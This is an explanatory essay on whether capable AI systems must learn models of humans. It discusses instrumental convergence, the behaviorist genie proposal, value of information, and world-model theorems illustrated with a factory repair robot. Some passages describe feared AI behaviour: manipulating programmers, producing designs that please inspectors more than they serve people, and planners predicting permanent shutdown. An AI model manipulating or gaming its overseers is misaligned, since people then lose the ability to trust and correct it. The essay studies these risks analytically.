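# Whether any capable system acting in the world is driven to model humans

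## The claim that capable machines must learn about people

In artificial intelligence (AI) research, a human model is anything inside a system that carries information about people and improves the system's predictions or choices. Engineers build some human models on purpose, such as one that a music service uses to predict which songs a listener will skip. Others form when a system learns from data that reflect human behavior. A program trained to forecast the queue at a post office will learn the effect of the lunch hour without being given any information about lunch breaks.

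Several writers on AI safety suspect that capable machines can hardly avoid learning models of humans. They reason that people cause much of what happens in most places where a machine might work, so a machine that predicts or plans well there will end up with information about them, whatever its makers intended. This matters to them because some of the dangers they expect from advanced AI, above all manipulation, depend on a machine that understands people. Developers could keep their most powerful systems out of work that gives rise to human models, but only if some kinds of work don't.

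The suspicion that capable machines must learn about people grew out of an older discussion of goals. Stephen Omohundro argued in 2008 that advanced AI systems with very different purposes would share certain "basic drives". In *The Superintelligent Will*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2012) developed this idea into a thesis about the means that intelligent agents have reason to pursue. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), explored the opposite possibility in *Behaviorist genie*, an entry on Arbital, a website for explaining technical ideas. The entry describes a powerful AI that understands materials and machines very well but is deliberately designed to understand minds poorly. Ramana Kumar and Scott Garrabrant (2019), in *Thoughts on Human Models*, then asked safety researchers to put more effort into AI that works without human models, while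 conceding that such models look hard to avoid.

### Three grades of human model

Human models differ in how much detail they hold, and a café is enough to show the range.

A *statistical* human model captures regularities in groups. A café owner who orders twice as much milk for Monday as for Sunday has one, and she could use it even if she had never met a customer. A *behavioural* human model predicts what a person will do in a given situation. The barista expects the man who comes in at eight to ask for a flat white, and to leave if the queue reaches the door. A *psychological* human model represents what a person believes and wants. When a woman pushes at the locked side door, the barista understands that she wants to come in and thinks it is the entrance. He can therefore predict what she will do when somebody points to the other door, even if he has never seen anyone make this mistake.

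The psychological grade mainly adds predictions for situations that past behaviour does not cover. *Embodied AI Agents* (2025) calls this kind of model a "mental world model", to distinguish it from a model of physical surroundings, and lists among its components the user's goals and beliefs, including beliefs about what other people believe. In practice, the psychological and behavioural grades are hard to tell apart, because a system that has seen enough people push at locked doors will look from outside as if it understood them.

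### The argument and its three conclusions

Stated in premises, the argument is short.

1. People influence most of the outcomes that matter.
2. Good prediction or planning needs information about whatever influences the outcome.
3. Training picks up such information when it is available and useful.

It seems to follow that a capable system which learns in the world will contain a human model. But writers on the subject slide between three different claims here:

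- the system would benefit from a human model;
- the system cannot succeed without one;
- the system will in fact acquire one.

The easiest claim to establish, and the weakest, is that a system would benefit from modelling humans. Arbital's *Instrumental convergence* gives the example of a traveller who could get to San Francisco by buying a $20,000 plane ticket. That would be better than staying at home, but the traveller won't buy it because somebody else sells a ticket for $400. Similarly, modelling humans might be better than doing nothing, but some other method might work better still. To show that a system cannot succeed without modelling humans, one has to rule out those other methods.

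Whether a particular system acquires a model of humans is a factual question, separate from whether it needs one. A system may acquire a model it could have managed without, because its data were full of people and the information was easy to learn. It may also need a model, never acquire one, and so fail at its task.

The premises are weaker than they look. "Most of the outcomes that matter" means outcomes that matter to people, and people care about things that people affect. A system that predicts Neptune's orbit well is a good predictor, even though nobody influences that orbit. The premise about information is too strong. A thermostat can hold an office at twenty degrees without any information about the workers who open windows and bring in heaters, because it measures the temperature and reacts. A system can correct for what people have done instead of predicting what they will do.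 The premise about training depends mostly on the words "available and useful", since the pressure to learn about people depends on how useful the information would be. Usefulness is defined differently for systems that predict and systems that act.

### Predictive pressure

Engineers train most learning systems by showing them data, measuring the error in their guesses, and adjusting their internal numbers to reduce it. When people have influenced the data, information about people can help reduce the error. This creates a push towards modelling people, called predictive pressure.

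Mutual information measures how large that push can be. The mutual information between two things is the number of bits by which knowing one reduces uncertainty about the other:

I(X; Y) = H(X) − H(X | Y)

H(X) is the uncertainty about X, and H(X | Y) is the uncertainty that remains for someone who knows Y. Suppose an office lamp is on half the time, so that someone guessing whether it is on, with no other evidence, faces one bit of uncertainty. Suppose also that the office is occupied half the time, and that the lamp is on 90% of the time when the office is occupied and 10% of the time when it is empty. A guesser who knows whether the office is occupied then has about 0.47 bits of uncertainty left. The difference, about 0.53 bits, is the mutual information. If engineers score the guesses by log loss, a standard measure of error in machine learning that can be counted in bits, knowing whether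 the office is occupied lowers the best achievable average loss per guess by exactly that amount.

A real predictor has other evidence, though. Give it the reading of an electricity meter on the lamp's circuit, and the occupant's presence adds nothing, because the meter already gives the lamp away. What counts is the information that people add to everything else the system has, which one can write as C:

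I(X; Y | C) = H(X | C) − H(X | C, Y)

A system can face no pressure to model a person even when that person switches the lamp every time, which seriously qualifies the argument.

A second limit of mutual information, which Garrabrant himself has pointed out, is that it is a poor test of whether a system models anyone. The meter reading shares plenty of information with the occupant's habits, but nobody would call it a theory of the occupant. Almost every object people have touched carries some trace of them. To count as a human model, the trace must also improve the system's predictions or choices, and even then it may stay at the statistical grade.

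*Alignment By Default*, an essay about whether ordinary training might lead AI to learn human values, contains the boldest version of the predictive argument. It argues that any model of the real world with enough general predictive power will have human values embedded in it, since the world it has to predict includes the people who hold them. The essay gives the example of a simulation of every molecule in some human bodies. The simulation could predict those people's behavior, including their values, but no part of it would be labeled "values", and finding them among the molecules would be a hard problem of its own.

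No one can run that simulation, so systems with limited capacity have to summarise. Neural networks trained only to predict often turn out to have a single unit, or a simple combination of units, that responds to trees, because "tree" sums up many details in a form that is useful elsewhere. The essay predicts that "human" will work the same way, and gives about a 70% chance that a broad class of systems built for prediction would end up with a simple internal representation of human values. Limited capacity may therefore favour compact psychological concepts over brute detail. However, this reasoning applies only to general systems, which have to predict everything, or at least a great deal that involves people; a network that forecasts tides would not become more accurate by learning what people value.

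### Planning pressure

A system that chooses actions has a further reason to learn about people, because what they do can decide which action works best. Planning pressure is the push that comes from there. Its measure is the value of information, which Bostrom defines as the expected value of the best decisions an agent can make with a piece of information, minus the expected value of the best decisions it can make without it:

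Value of Y = E[ max E(U | a, Y) ] − max E(U | a)

U is whatever the agent is trying to achieve, and each "max" runs over the available actions a. Suppose a program schedules parcel deliveries, and a parcel counts as delivered if someone opens the door. Half of the households are home only in the morning and half only in the evening. Without information about the households, the program succeeds half the time, whichever slot it picks. If it has a record of when each household is home, it always succeeds, so the information is worth half a delivery per parcel. If the street also has a locker that works 95 times in 100, the program can send every parcel there, and the same information is worth only 0.05 of a delivery per parcel. If the effort of collecting the information outweighs that gain, the program does better without it.

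Bostrom points out that information that will never change a decision has no value to an agent that wants it only as a means, and that an agent with reliable expert advice may have little use for knowledge of its own. Storing and processing information also take resources. His example is the sea squirt larva, which swims until it finds a suitable rock, attaches itself permanently, and then digests part of its own brain.

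He treats the value of information as one instance of *instrumental convergence*, the pattern in which very different final goals give reasons to pursue the same intermediate means. A machine that wants paperclips and a machine that wants diamonds both need energy, so one can predict that either machine will seek energy without knowing which of the two goals it has. Arbital includes "learning about the world" among the likely convergent means. According to the entry, the pattern holds by default and for most goals, with exceptions, and does not require a separate drive to pursue the means. People buy plane tickets because they want to get somewhere, not because they have a "drive" to own tickets. Similarly, a planner with no curiosity would still seek information about people if it improved its plans.

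The step from learning about the world to learning about people needs more support than it usually gets. Arbital itself warns that convergence is easier to believe for broad strategies than for narrow ones, since there are few alternatives to "acquire resources" but many to "acquire resources by mining them with pickaxes". Learning about people is a narrower strategy than learning about the world, and another strategy, such as using a locker, may work better. The broad thesis is also disputed. J. Dmitri Gallow's *Instrumental Convergence?* tests it with decision theory, and its initial examples of common means are self-preservation, keeping one's desires, self-improvement and gathering resources, but not knowledge of people. Theorems about world models do not by themselves show that capable agents must learn about people either. A world model is information in a system that predicts how its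 environment changes, including in response to the system's actions. *General agents contain world models* (2025) proves that an agent competent at a varied enough set of goals must have learned such a model, and *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the result to chance and hidden information. But a world model need not capture every aspect of the environment, as *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) notes.

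### Yudkowsky's behaviorist genie

If these pressures are real, a developer who wants a powerful AI that lacks a detailed understanding of people has to resist them deliberately. Yudkowsky proposed doing this with a "behaviorist genie". In this literature, a genie is an AI that carries out orders of limited scope for a user. A behaviorist genie is one whose makers have stopped it from modelling minds in more detail than an approved class of models allows, so it could still model humans, but only crudely. Arbital compares it to a follower of B. F. Skinner, from the period when psychologists thought it disreputable to discuss what goes on inside people's heads. Yudkowsky hoped this one restriction would ease several problems, such as an AI manipulating its programmers or running simulations of people detailed enough to be conscious.

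He describes two ways to build one. In the first, a cleanly designed system, the AI would detect from inside when a modelling problem was becoming a problem about a mind and send it to the approved class of models. The second is an AI that does not improve itself, runs on algorithms its makers know, and has capabilities so carefully limited that it is bad at modelling humans.

The genie's makers would need a reliable way to detect every time the AI tried to model a human, and Yudkowsky adds that this includes modelling other things that people partly affect. The price of wheat and the water level behind a dam are examples. If people influence most outcomes that matter, the detector would have to cover most of what the AI thinks about. Human monitors could approve each new subject by hand, but Yudkowsky doubts that they could keep up with an AI that started on a new subject involving people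 every second.

Yudkowsky takes the possibility that a capable AI will learn to model people seriously enough to design mechanisms against it. But he thinks at least some important work does not require such a model. He expects that an AI that understands technology and knows almost nothing about minds could achieve things that would change the world's situation.

Paul Christiano, another AI safety researcher, replied in a comment under the entry that he would find it shocking if people accepted such a massive loss of efficacy for the sake of safety. He thought it would take a very well-coordinated group or world, and the failure of every other reasonable approach. He also doubted that the restriction would help much, because if developers can control an AI only until it starts thinking about people, something is already deeply wrong with it. On his view, builders will not give up human models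 because their systems would be much less effective without them. He does not say that an AI without human models would be unable to do anything impressive.

### A transit system for a new city

Kumar and Garrabrant imagine developers who have built a very capable AI and want to use it to design a new city's mass transit system. The developers run it in isolation on invented city data, then on more unusual invented data, and read the results. The designs look reasonable and come with supporting arguments and figures. Kumar and Garrabrant ask whether the developers should then use the AI on the real city and build what it proposes.

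Kumar and Garrabrant would trust an AI's designs for a city more if the AI had no model of humans. An AI that has learned what people approve of may produce designs that suit its inspectors better than they suit the city, so the inspectors' approval is weaker evidence that a design is good. They also fear that software bugs do more damage in a system that has information about human preferences, and that an AI with a good understanding of psychology can manipulate people more easily.

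They then list obstacles to building systems without human models. Under "usefulness" they observe that such a system is hard to put to good use. Someone has to turn a vague wish into a precise task that makes no reference to people, and humans must do that work either alone or with the help of other systems that do not model humans. Even if a machine could prove any theorem, or place atoms exactly where its users want them, it is not obvious how to get from there to a better future. Under "performance competitiveness" they raise the possibility that modelling humans is the best way to do certain jobs well, for reasons unrelated to explaining the job to the machine. For example, developers may want to copy some human ability, and information about human preferences may come along with it in a form that is hard to separate from the ability.

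These difficulties affect different parts of the argument. The worry about usefulness concerns how people tell a machine what they want, while the worry about performance concerns pressure on the machine itself. In the first case, people can in principle keep the knowledge of what they want in their own heads, without the machine having it.

The transit example contains both, since "design a transit system" can mean several tasks that need different grades of human model. If the planners supply a table of how many people travel between each pair of districts, and ask for the network with the shortest total travel time on a fixed budget, the only human model needed is that table, which is statistical. The rest is computation on a map. But a new line changes these numbers, as some people leave their cars at home and, in time, some move house. A system that has to allow for this needs to predict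 responses to fares and delays, which is behavioural modelling. It needs to model beliefs and wishes when the plan has to win a referendum, or when the training rewards designs that inspectors like.

*An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (2020) describes an extreme way to avoid human models. Its "STEM AI" would train only on abstract problems in science, engineering and mathematics, while its developers inspected its internals to check that it was modelling nothing else. Kumar and Garrabrant had already remarked that an AI trained in a computer-generated virtual world seems much less likely to develop human models than one trained on human text and video. This point concerns the availability of information, since a system cannot pick up information that never reaches it, however strong the pressure to model humans.

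### How many bits about what people want

The safety researcher Rohin Shah replied to Kumar and Garrabrant that avoiding human models necessarily greatly reduces performance. An AI system could behave in many ways or have many goals, he argued, and selecting the one that people want takes information. Each bit halves the number of possibilities, so twenty bits will pick out one from about a million. A general preference for plans with little impact on the world supplies a few bits. The most useful systems will be those that obtain and correctly interpret the most bits about what humans want, and a system with that many bits understands humans very well and so can model them. In his view, the limit on a system without those bits lies somewhere between Apple's Siri, as it was then, and the artificial companion in the film *Her*.

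This argument is hard to fault when applied to assistants. An assistant that books a family holiday well has to know things about the family that nobody will write down. Shah meant the point to include implicit models of humans, ones that no engineer would recognise as such.

The claim does not hold for all capable systems. For a program that finds the prime factors of 300-digit numbers, the full table of right answers would not fit in the observable universe, and picking it out from all possible tables of that size would take an enormous number of bits. Yet the one-line instruction "return the primes whose product is the input" states what people want from the program, and every entry follows by calculation. The number of bits needed to select a behaviour and the number of bits about people are therefore different quantities, and they are close only when the task has no short description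 that leaves people out. This is consistent with Shah's view that building AI systems without human models is probably technically feasible, though he doubted that developers would be in a position to forgo the most useful systems. His conclusion is about usefulness to people and competition between developers.

The argument also leaves out a reason to model people that doesn't depend on how many bits the goal contains. It is based on the amount of information about what people want, but a planner may also need to know what they will do. A system with a one-line goal and no interest in anyone's wishes would still gain from predicting the people who could get in its way.

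### What settles the amount

Garrabrant and Shah discussed the disagreement in a recorded conversation in February 2021. Shah suggested rating how much a system models humans on a scale from 0 to 10. He claimed that a system's place on the scale depends mainly on what its makers are trying to get it to do, and less on where its training feedback comes from. On this view, a physics system might learn rather little about people even if people supplied every rating during its training. A sales system would learn a lot about customers even if all its feedback came from an automatic count of purchases.

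Garrabrant pressed him on one kind of feedback. Human judges may score only the result, or they may also score the process, the steps by which the system got there. Judgements of process, Garrabrant argued, bring in the richness of being human even when the task has kept it out. Shah largely agreed, and said at the end that he had begun the conversation with a stronger claim. With numbers he was openly making up, he guessed that feedback on process might multiply the human information in a physics system by ten and add about 1% to that in a sales system. The amended claim is better than the original. The task comes first, and the source of feedback makes the most difference where the task has few people in it. (Shah would still bet against training a good general scientific reasoner without learning from people, though his reason there is how hard it would be to get such a system to reason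 at all.)

*AI and World Models* (2026) supports the emphasis on the task with a comparison. A world model that checks a household robot's next move for physical danger has to forecast the physical world. One that blocks any harmful output of an AI must also forecast the human social world, because advice can cause harm through what people do with it. Both components act as a veto, and whether they must model people depends on the range of harms they have to catch.

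However, a single scale doesn't distinguish between kinds of modelling. A national census and one man's theory of his brother's grudges might get the same score, though they would be useful for quite different things. For any particular system, it is more informative to ask by what route people affect its success and what grade of human model that route rewards. For the program that forecasts the post office queue, the route is the data, and the reward mostly stops at the statistical grade. The program has to predict a number of customers, and modelling what any one of them believes would improve the forecast very little.

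## A repair robot that can call an engineer

*General agents contain world models*, by Jonathan Richens and three colleagues at Google DeepMind, uses a maintenance robot to illustrate the kind of goal its theorem covers. When a machine on a factory floor stops, the robot can succeed in two ways. It can repair the machine itself through a fixed series of actions, each of which must have the right result before it starts the next, or it can find an engineer and alert her to the fault. The example is also a convenient first case for the question of human models, because it involves only one person, and she matters only some of the time.

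### What the engineer's timetable is worth

Suppose that the repair works 60% of the time. The engineer can always mend the machine but is in the building on only half of days, and the robot has time to try just one of the two options. Without information about which days she works, it can always attempt the repair and succeed with probability 0.6, or always go looking for her and succeed with probability 0.5. It does better to repair. With her timetable, it can go to her on the days when she is in and attempt the repair on the others:

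0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.8

Knowing the timetable raises the chance of success from 0.6 to 0.8, so the value of information is 0.2, or one extra working machine for every five faults.

If the repair never fails, the timetable is worth nothing. The engineer still comes in on half of days and can still mend the machine, but her presence never changes what the robot should do. More generally, if the repair works with probability r, and r is at least one half, the timetable is worth (1 − r)/2. That is 0.2 for the robot above and 0.05 for a robot that succeeds nine times in ten. If r is below one half, the timetable is worth r/2, which falls to zero as r does, because a robot that can't repair anything should look for the engineer every day. Planning pressure to model the engineer is therefore strongest when the repair works half the time. Above that point, the robot gains less from information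 about her as it gets better at repairs, which counts against the expectation that human modelling grows steadily with capability.

The figures also depend on the robot being short of time. If it had time to look for the engineer first and come back to the machine when she was out, it would succeed 80% of the time without the timetable. The timetable would then save it only some walking.

A timetable is a behavioural human model of the barest kind. It predicts where one person will be, and contains nothing about why.

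### Which facts can have value

Everitt, Carey and colleagues (2021), in *Agent Incentives*, give a general condition for when a fact can be worth having. They draw the situation as a diagram, with a node for the decision, a node for the score that the agent is trying to raise, and a node for every other relevant fact. Arrows run from causes to effects, and an arrow into the decision means that the agent observes that fact before it chooses. A fact X has value if adding an arrow from X to the decision raises the best expected score the agent can achieve. Everitt and colleagues proved that a diagram leaves room for this exactly when

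X and U are not d-separated, given D and the agent's other observations,

where D is the decision and U is the part of the score that D affects. "D-separated" means that the facts held fixed block every path in the diagram along which X could carry information about U. In one of their examples, a university wants to predict applicants' grades. The applicant's high school passes the test, because schooling affects grades. Gender fails it, because in this imagined group of students nothing connects gender to grades.

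The engineer's presence also passes, because it affects whether asking for her will work. But direct observation can make other information redundant, as with the electricity meter on the office lamp. If the robot can see her at her desk, it gains nothing from knowing why she came in, provided that her reasons affect the outcome only by bringing her in.

The robot's choices will still depend on those reasons. If the trains stop running, she stays at home and the robot attempts the repair, though it has no information about trains. Everitt and colleagues say there is a "response incentive" on a fact when every optimal way of deciding responds to it, whether or not the agent observes it. Their grade predictor can respond to race through the high school, without receiving race as an input. A machine may therefore adjust closely to people's circumstances without representing them.

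The condition has two limits. First, it identifies facts that can have value, but whether they do depends on the numbers. The robot whose repair never fails has the same diagram as the one whose repair fails 40% of the time. Second, it covers only facts that the decision does not influence. The engineer's timetable qualifies, but whether she comes when the robot calls does not, because that depends on the call. Applying the condition to a reaction requires asking about a disposition that exists beforehand, such as how ready she is to leave her desk.

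### The good regulator theorem

A positive value of information means that a model would help. Whether every successful agent must have one is a harder question. The roboticist Rodney Brooks argued in 1991 that an agent doesn't need a model, because the world is its own best model and a machine can simply react to it. The best-known argument that a model is necessary is Conant and Ashby's *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model* (1970).

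Conant and Ashby called anything that acts to keep outcomes under control a regulator, such as an airport's control tower or a hunter aiming at a pheasant. They counted a regulator as more successful when its outcomes had lower entropy, the uncertainty H in the formula for mutual information. They proved that the simplest of the most successful regulators follows a fixed rule, with one action for each state of the system.

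The proof starts with a regulator that, in some state, sometimes acts to produce one outcome and sometimes another. Shifting some probability to the likelier outcome would lower the entropy, so this regulator is not among the most successful. In the most successful regulators, then, all the actions used in a given state must lead to the same outcome. Dropping all but one of those actions makes a regulator simpler without making it less successful, and leaves a rule that assigns an action to each state. Conant and Ashby called such a rule a model of the system, while granting that equally successful regulators could fail to be models if they were needlessly complicated.

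The weak point is the definition of "model", which includes rules that assign the same action to every state. When the repair never fails, the simplest optimal robot repairs the machine every day, so it counts as a model of its workplace even though it ignores the engineer. Richens and colleagues also object that constant rules qualify. In *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem* (2021), John Wentworth wrote that the paper might have "the most misleading title and summary" of any mathematics paper Wentworth had seen. *The Algorithmic Regulator* (2025) records complaints that the definitions are loose and that the proof does not clearly establish the headline claim.

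Others have tried to repair the idea. *A "good regulator theorem" for embodied agents* (2025) proves that an observer can interpret any good regulator as having beliefs about its environment and updating them. However, the observer need not interpret it this way, and the model the observer ascribes need not match the true environment. Wentworth instead limited the information that the regulator can carry forward, and argued that the best regulator of minimal size must then build a real model inside itself. Only Wentworth's result would support a conclusion about what is inside the robot.

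### What the 2025 theorem requires and what it gives

Richens and colleagues avoid the old difficulty by requiring more of the agent and by defining a model in advance. Their environment has a finite number of states. In each state the agent chooses among at least two actions, and chance determines the next state. The probability that action a in state s leads to state s′, written P(s′ | s, a), does not change over time. A world model is a table of estimates of these probabilities with a known limit on the error. For the robot, one entry might be the estimated probability that the engineer answers when it calls her from the workshop.

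Two numbers describe how competent the agent is:

- The *goal depth* n is the largest number of sub-goals that the agent can handle in sequence. A repair with twelve steps has depth 12. When a goal offers alternatives, its depth is that of the longest one.
- The *failure rate* δ compares the agent with the best possible agent. For every goal up to depth n, and from every starting state, its chance of success must be at least (1 − δ) times the best achievable chance.

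When the engineer is in, the best achievable chance of dealing with the broken machine is 1. A robot that attempts the repair anyway succeeds with probability 0.6, so its failure rate is at least 0.4.

The theorem holds for any agent that has a failure rate below 1 on all goals up to some depth n greater than 1. The choices that such an agent would make, given various goals, are enough to determine an estimate of every transition probability in its environment, and the error in each estimate is at most

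√( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

where P is the true probability. The theorem assumes nothing about how the agent works inside or how its makers trained it. A robot that nobody designed to have a world model must have one in this sense, if it is competent enough.

### How either-or goals reveal the model

The proof gives a procedure for extracting the table. Suppose a tester wants to find out what the robot's behaviour implies about the chance that the engineer answers a call. The tester gives the robot a goal that requires it to press either a green button or a red one, and then ring the engineer ten times, going back to the phone each time. The robot succeeds if it pressed green and she answers at most k times, or if it pressed red and she answers more than k times. The tester only needs to see which button the robot presses, since a competent robot will press the one that goes with the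 likelier result.

The tester then repeats the question for k = 0, 1, 2 and so on. If the engineer answers 70% of calls, the chance that she answers at most six out of ten is about 0.35, and the chance that she answers at most seven is about 0.62. A perfect robot therefore presses red up to k = 6 and changes to green at k = 7, and the tester concludes that the engineer answers a call with a probability of about 0.7. More calls give a finer estimate. Each call takes two sub-goals, one for getting to the phone and ringing, and one for the result. Pressing the button adds one more, so m calls make a goal of depth 2m + 1.

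An imperfect robot may change buttons in the wrong place, but not far from the right one, because pressing the button for a much less likely result would push its failure rate above δ. This is why δ appears in the bound on the error. A failure rate of one half makes the bound about 1.4 times as large, but a deep enough goal will reduce it again for any failure rate below 1.

At n = 101, which allows fifty calls, and δ = 0, the error bound for an event of probability 0.5 is about 0.07. For an event of probability 0.01, it is about 0.014, which is larger than the probability itself, so an agent could treat the event as impossible and still meet the standard. Guaranteeing an error of at most a tenth of that probability would require an n of nearly 20,000. Richens and colleagues conclude that any agent with a limited depth or a non-zero failure rate can fail to learn sufficiently rare transitions.

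Many of the things people do to machines are rare in this way. A supervisor might halt the robot on one shift in a hundred, or a cleaner might occasionally unplug it. The theorem does not guarantee that even a very capable agent will learn about such interventions. The agent may still learn about them for other reasons, such as a heavy penalty in training each time one happened.

### One-step goals and a 20-state test

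The bound is undefined when n = 1 because it divides by zero. For this case, Richens and colleagues proved separately that an agent whose goal depends only on the immediate result of its next action needs no world model, even if it is optimal. It has to pick the best action, but it does not need the probability that the action will work. For example, in an environment where every action has the same effect, every choice is optimal whatever the probabilities are, so the agent's choices contain no information about them.

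Short-sighted agents can still have a use for human models. A robot that only ever picks the better of two options for today's fault needs no table of probabilities, but it gains 0.2 from knowing the engineer's timetable. Information about a person can improve a choice without amounting to a world model in the theorem's sense, which requires much more.

Richens and colleagues also tested the extraction on simulated agents. They generated random environments with 20 states and five actions, where each action had at most five possible results. The agents learned from between 500 and 10,000 steps of random exploration. The researchers then questioned them using a simplified version of the either-or goals and compared the recovered probabilities with the true ones. Deeper goals reduced the error more when the agent had more experience. After 500 steps, the average error fell from 0.171 with goals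 of depth 10 to 0.155 with goals of depth 600. After 10,000 steps, it fell from 0.066 to 0.031 between the same depths.

All of these agents failed completely on some goals, which violates the theorem's assumption about failure rates. The extraction procedure still recovered a model from their choices alone, as long as their average performance was good. But every agent had learned an explicit model and planned with it. The experiment therefore shows that a model can be recovered from behaviour when the agent has one. It is not evidence that agents built without a model develop one, and that claim rests on the proof.

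### When the surroundings change

The 2025 theorem is about an agent that gets new goals in a fixed environment. Richens and Everitt (2024), in *Robust Agents Learn Causal World Models*, had already studied an agent that keeps one goal while its environment changes. The changes are interventions that force a variable to take a certain value, shift it, or hide it from the agent, and the agent can tell which change has occurred. If the agent chooses optimally after every such change and every random mixture of them, then in almost all environments its choices determine the causal structure and the probabilities of everything that influences its score. If it falls slightly short of optimal, the model recovered from its choices may lack some weak causal links, and the model's errors grow in proportion to the shortfall.

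A causal model contains information that a table of transition probabilities can lack. Suppose the engineer's van is parked outside whenever she is in. The robot could treat the van as a sign of her presence and do well for years, until a colleague borrows the van or the firm moves the car park. To keep performing well through changes like these, the robot needs the information that the engineer brings the van, not the other way round. The same transition table can fit either direction of causation between two things that occur together. Richens and colleagues point out that adapting to new surroundings therefore requires strictly more knowledge than pursuing new goals.

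The causal result is therefore the more relevant of the two for systems that work among people, whose habits change. If people's behaviour affects the score, and the system stays close to optimal however someone alters that behaviour, it must have learned how the behaviour affects the outcome.

The assumptions are demanding, however. The agent's decision must not affect the environment. That holds for a system that labels images or predicts grades, but not for a robot that interrupts an engineer. "Almost all environments" excludes finely balanced cases, such as one where a variable changes the spread of the results but not their average. The extraction uses unlimited, exact information about what the agent would do. *Math for AI safety* (2026) lists the number of experiments needed in practice as an open problem, and stresses that the theorem does not settle how, or even whether, the agent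 represents the model internally.

### Randomness, hidden facts and memory

The 2025 theorem assumes that the robot sees the complete state of its environment and never acts at random. A real robot cannot see through walls, and many training methods produce agents that randomise. Santiago Cifuentes's extension, *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, drops both assumptions. For agents that randomise, the extension requires a failure rate below one half, because an agent allowed to fail half the time could choose between the green and red buttons by tossing a coin, and the tester would learn nothing from its choices.

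The result for hidden states still defines goals in terms of the true states, so an agent can achieve a goal without any sign that it has done so. In the proof, the agent wanders at random until the right state turns up, and only its first choice requires any information about the world. If the goals referred to observations instead, an agent to which every state looked the same could be optimal without learning anything about the true states. Cifuentes adds that the result might fail if the agent also had to hurry. The robot is therefore certain to model the hidden engineer only if its goals depend on where she really is.

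*What Capable Agents Must Know* (Nayebi, 2026) replaces the worst case with the average and treats the agent's choices as bets. Suppose that the engineer answers three calls in four, and the robot has to bet on whether she will answer the next one. Its best strategy is always to bet that she will, which wins 75% of the time. If the robot instead bets with probability w that she won't, it wins with probability 0.75 − 0.5w, which is a fraction w/1.5 below the best. A robot whose shortfall is at most 5% must therefore have w at or below 0.075. An agent with a low average shortfall over many such bets must draw the distinctions that the bets depend on, except where the odds are close to even.

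The robot should make the same bet on an engineer who answers 60% of calls as on one who answers 90%, so a robot that faces only bets of this kind need not tell them apart. To recover the actual probability that the engineer answers, Nayebi has the agent choose between betting on the engineer and a series of lotteries with known odds. How detailed the agent's model must be therefore depends on its tasks. As the paper notes, no theorem of this type can show that an agent must distinguish things that its goals never test.

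An agent may also need to remember facts it can't currently observe. *What Must Generalist Agents Remember?* (Yamin, Deka and colleagues, 2026) considers agents that work in several environments without being told which one they are in. For example, two factories might have identical corridors, with the engineer's office on the left in one and on the right in the other. A robot that does nearly as well as possible in both must arrive at the corridor with different memories in each, because the corridor looks the same but the correct turn differs. Yamin and colleagues prove this for cases where good performance takes the agent through the shared spot and no single action there is good enough in both environments. If one action is good enough in both, the robot can forget which factory it is in. Recovering the transition probabilities from the robot's memory also requires extra goals that test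 its predictions one step ahead, and a memory that retains enough information to value those goals.

Three other papers make the same dependence on tasks explicit. *World Models in Pieces* (2026) checks the model one transition at a time, for agents that are competent at only some goals. *Affordances Enable Partial World Modeling with LLMs* (2026) proves that an agent that plans well over a restricted set of actions has an accurate partial model covering those actions. *Calculating Mutual Information between a Reward Maximizer and its Environment* (2026) notes that some tasks clearly need no full model, and measures how many bits of information about the environment an optimal agent's behaviour contains.

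### Where people come in

None of these theorems is about people. The either-or goals work just as well in a world with only one agent, and Richens and colleagues suggest that solitary tasks of this sort could have produced abilities that some biologists trace to life in complex societies. The theorems imply that an agent models humans only if its environment includes people, who then count, like opponents or partners, as part of whatever determines the next state.

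Whether the robot must model the engineer then depends on its goals. It could be excellent at thousands of repairs, some of them hundreds of steps long, without ever facing a goal that depends on what the engineer does. The theorems would then guarantee a detailed model of pumps and bearings, but not a model of her. A general household assistant is different because many of its goals depend on what the family does next. Agents that are competent at a rich set of goals involving people must model people, which few would have doubted, but the same conclusion does not follow for a capable specialist.

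Even in the favourable case, the theorems give only a table of probabilities. One entry might be a 70% chance that the engineer answers a call from the workshop. That figure fits both an engineer who is conscientious but busy and one who ignores calls whenever she is annoyed with the robot. The table is a behavioural human model, and it contains no beliefs or wishes unless someone has already included them in the list of states.

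The results on memory come closest to implying that the robot must model the engineer's psychology. If she stops responding after three false alarms, the factory looks the same as before, but the robot should now attempt the repair itself. A robot that performs well must therefore store the difference in memory. A counter of false alarms would be enough, and the mathematics doesn't require more, though an observer might describe the robot as tracking whether she trusts it. Her change in behavior also strains the assumption that probabilities stay fixed over time. That assumption holds only if the environment's state includes her history with the robot, and because people learn and remember, this makes the number of states enormous.

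The theorem also assumes that every state can be reached from every other, which matters especially when the robot is modeling people. The proof needs this because the robot has to return to the phone repeatedly, and the tester asks about frequencies across those attempts. Nayebi makes the same assumption for the result that recovers transition probabilities. A factory where the engineer can resign for good, or where a supervisor can switch the robot off permanently, does not satisfy it. The theorem therefore doesn't cover permanent shutdown, the human action that matters most to a planner with long-term goals, because the robot can't make any more attempts afterward. Any argument that a capable planner must learn to predict permanent shutdown needs a different basis.

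## Forecasting the weather and forecasting electricity demand

The argument that capable systems are driven to model humans starts from the premise that people influence most of the outcomes that matter. A stronger version holds that people are the most consequential part of almost any real environment. One way to test this is to compare two forecasts for the same two days, one of Britain's weather and one of its electricity demand. The forecasts use overlapping data. Neither forecasting system chooses actions, so the only pressure to model people comes from the need to predict accurately.

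### How a machine learns the weather

The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF), which supplies forecasts to national weather services, has run a machine-learned model called AIFS in daily operation since February 2025. *An update to ECMWF's machine-learned weather forecast model AIFS* (Moldovan, Pinnington and colleagues, 2025) describes how it works. AIFS covers the globe with a grid of points about a quarter of a degree apart. It takes in two snapshots of the atmosphere, one for the present and one from six hours earlier, which include temperature, wind and humidity at 13 levels. It predicts the snapshot six hours ahead, then uses that prediction as the latest snapshot and repeats the step until the forecast reaches ten days.

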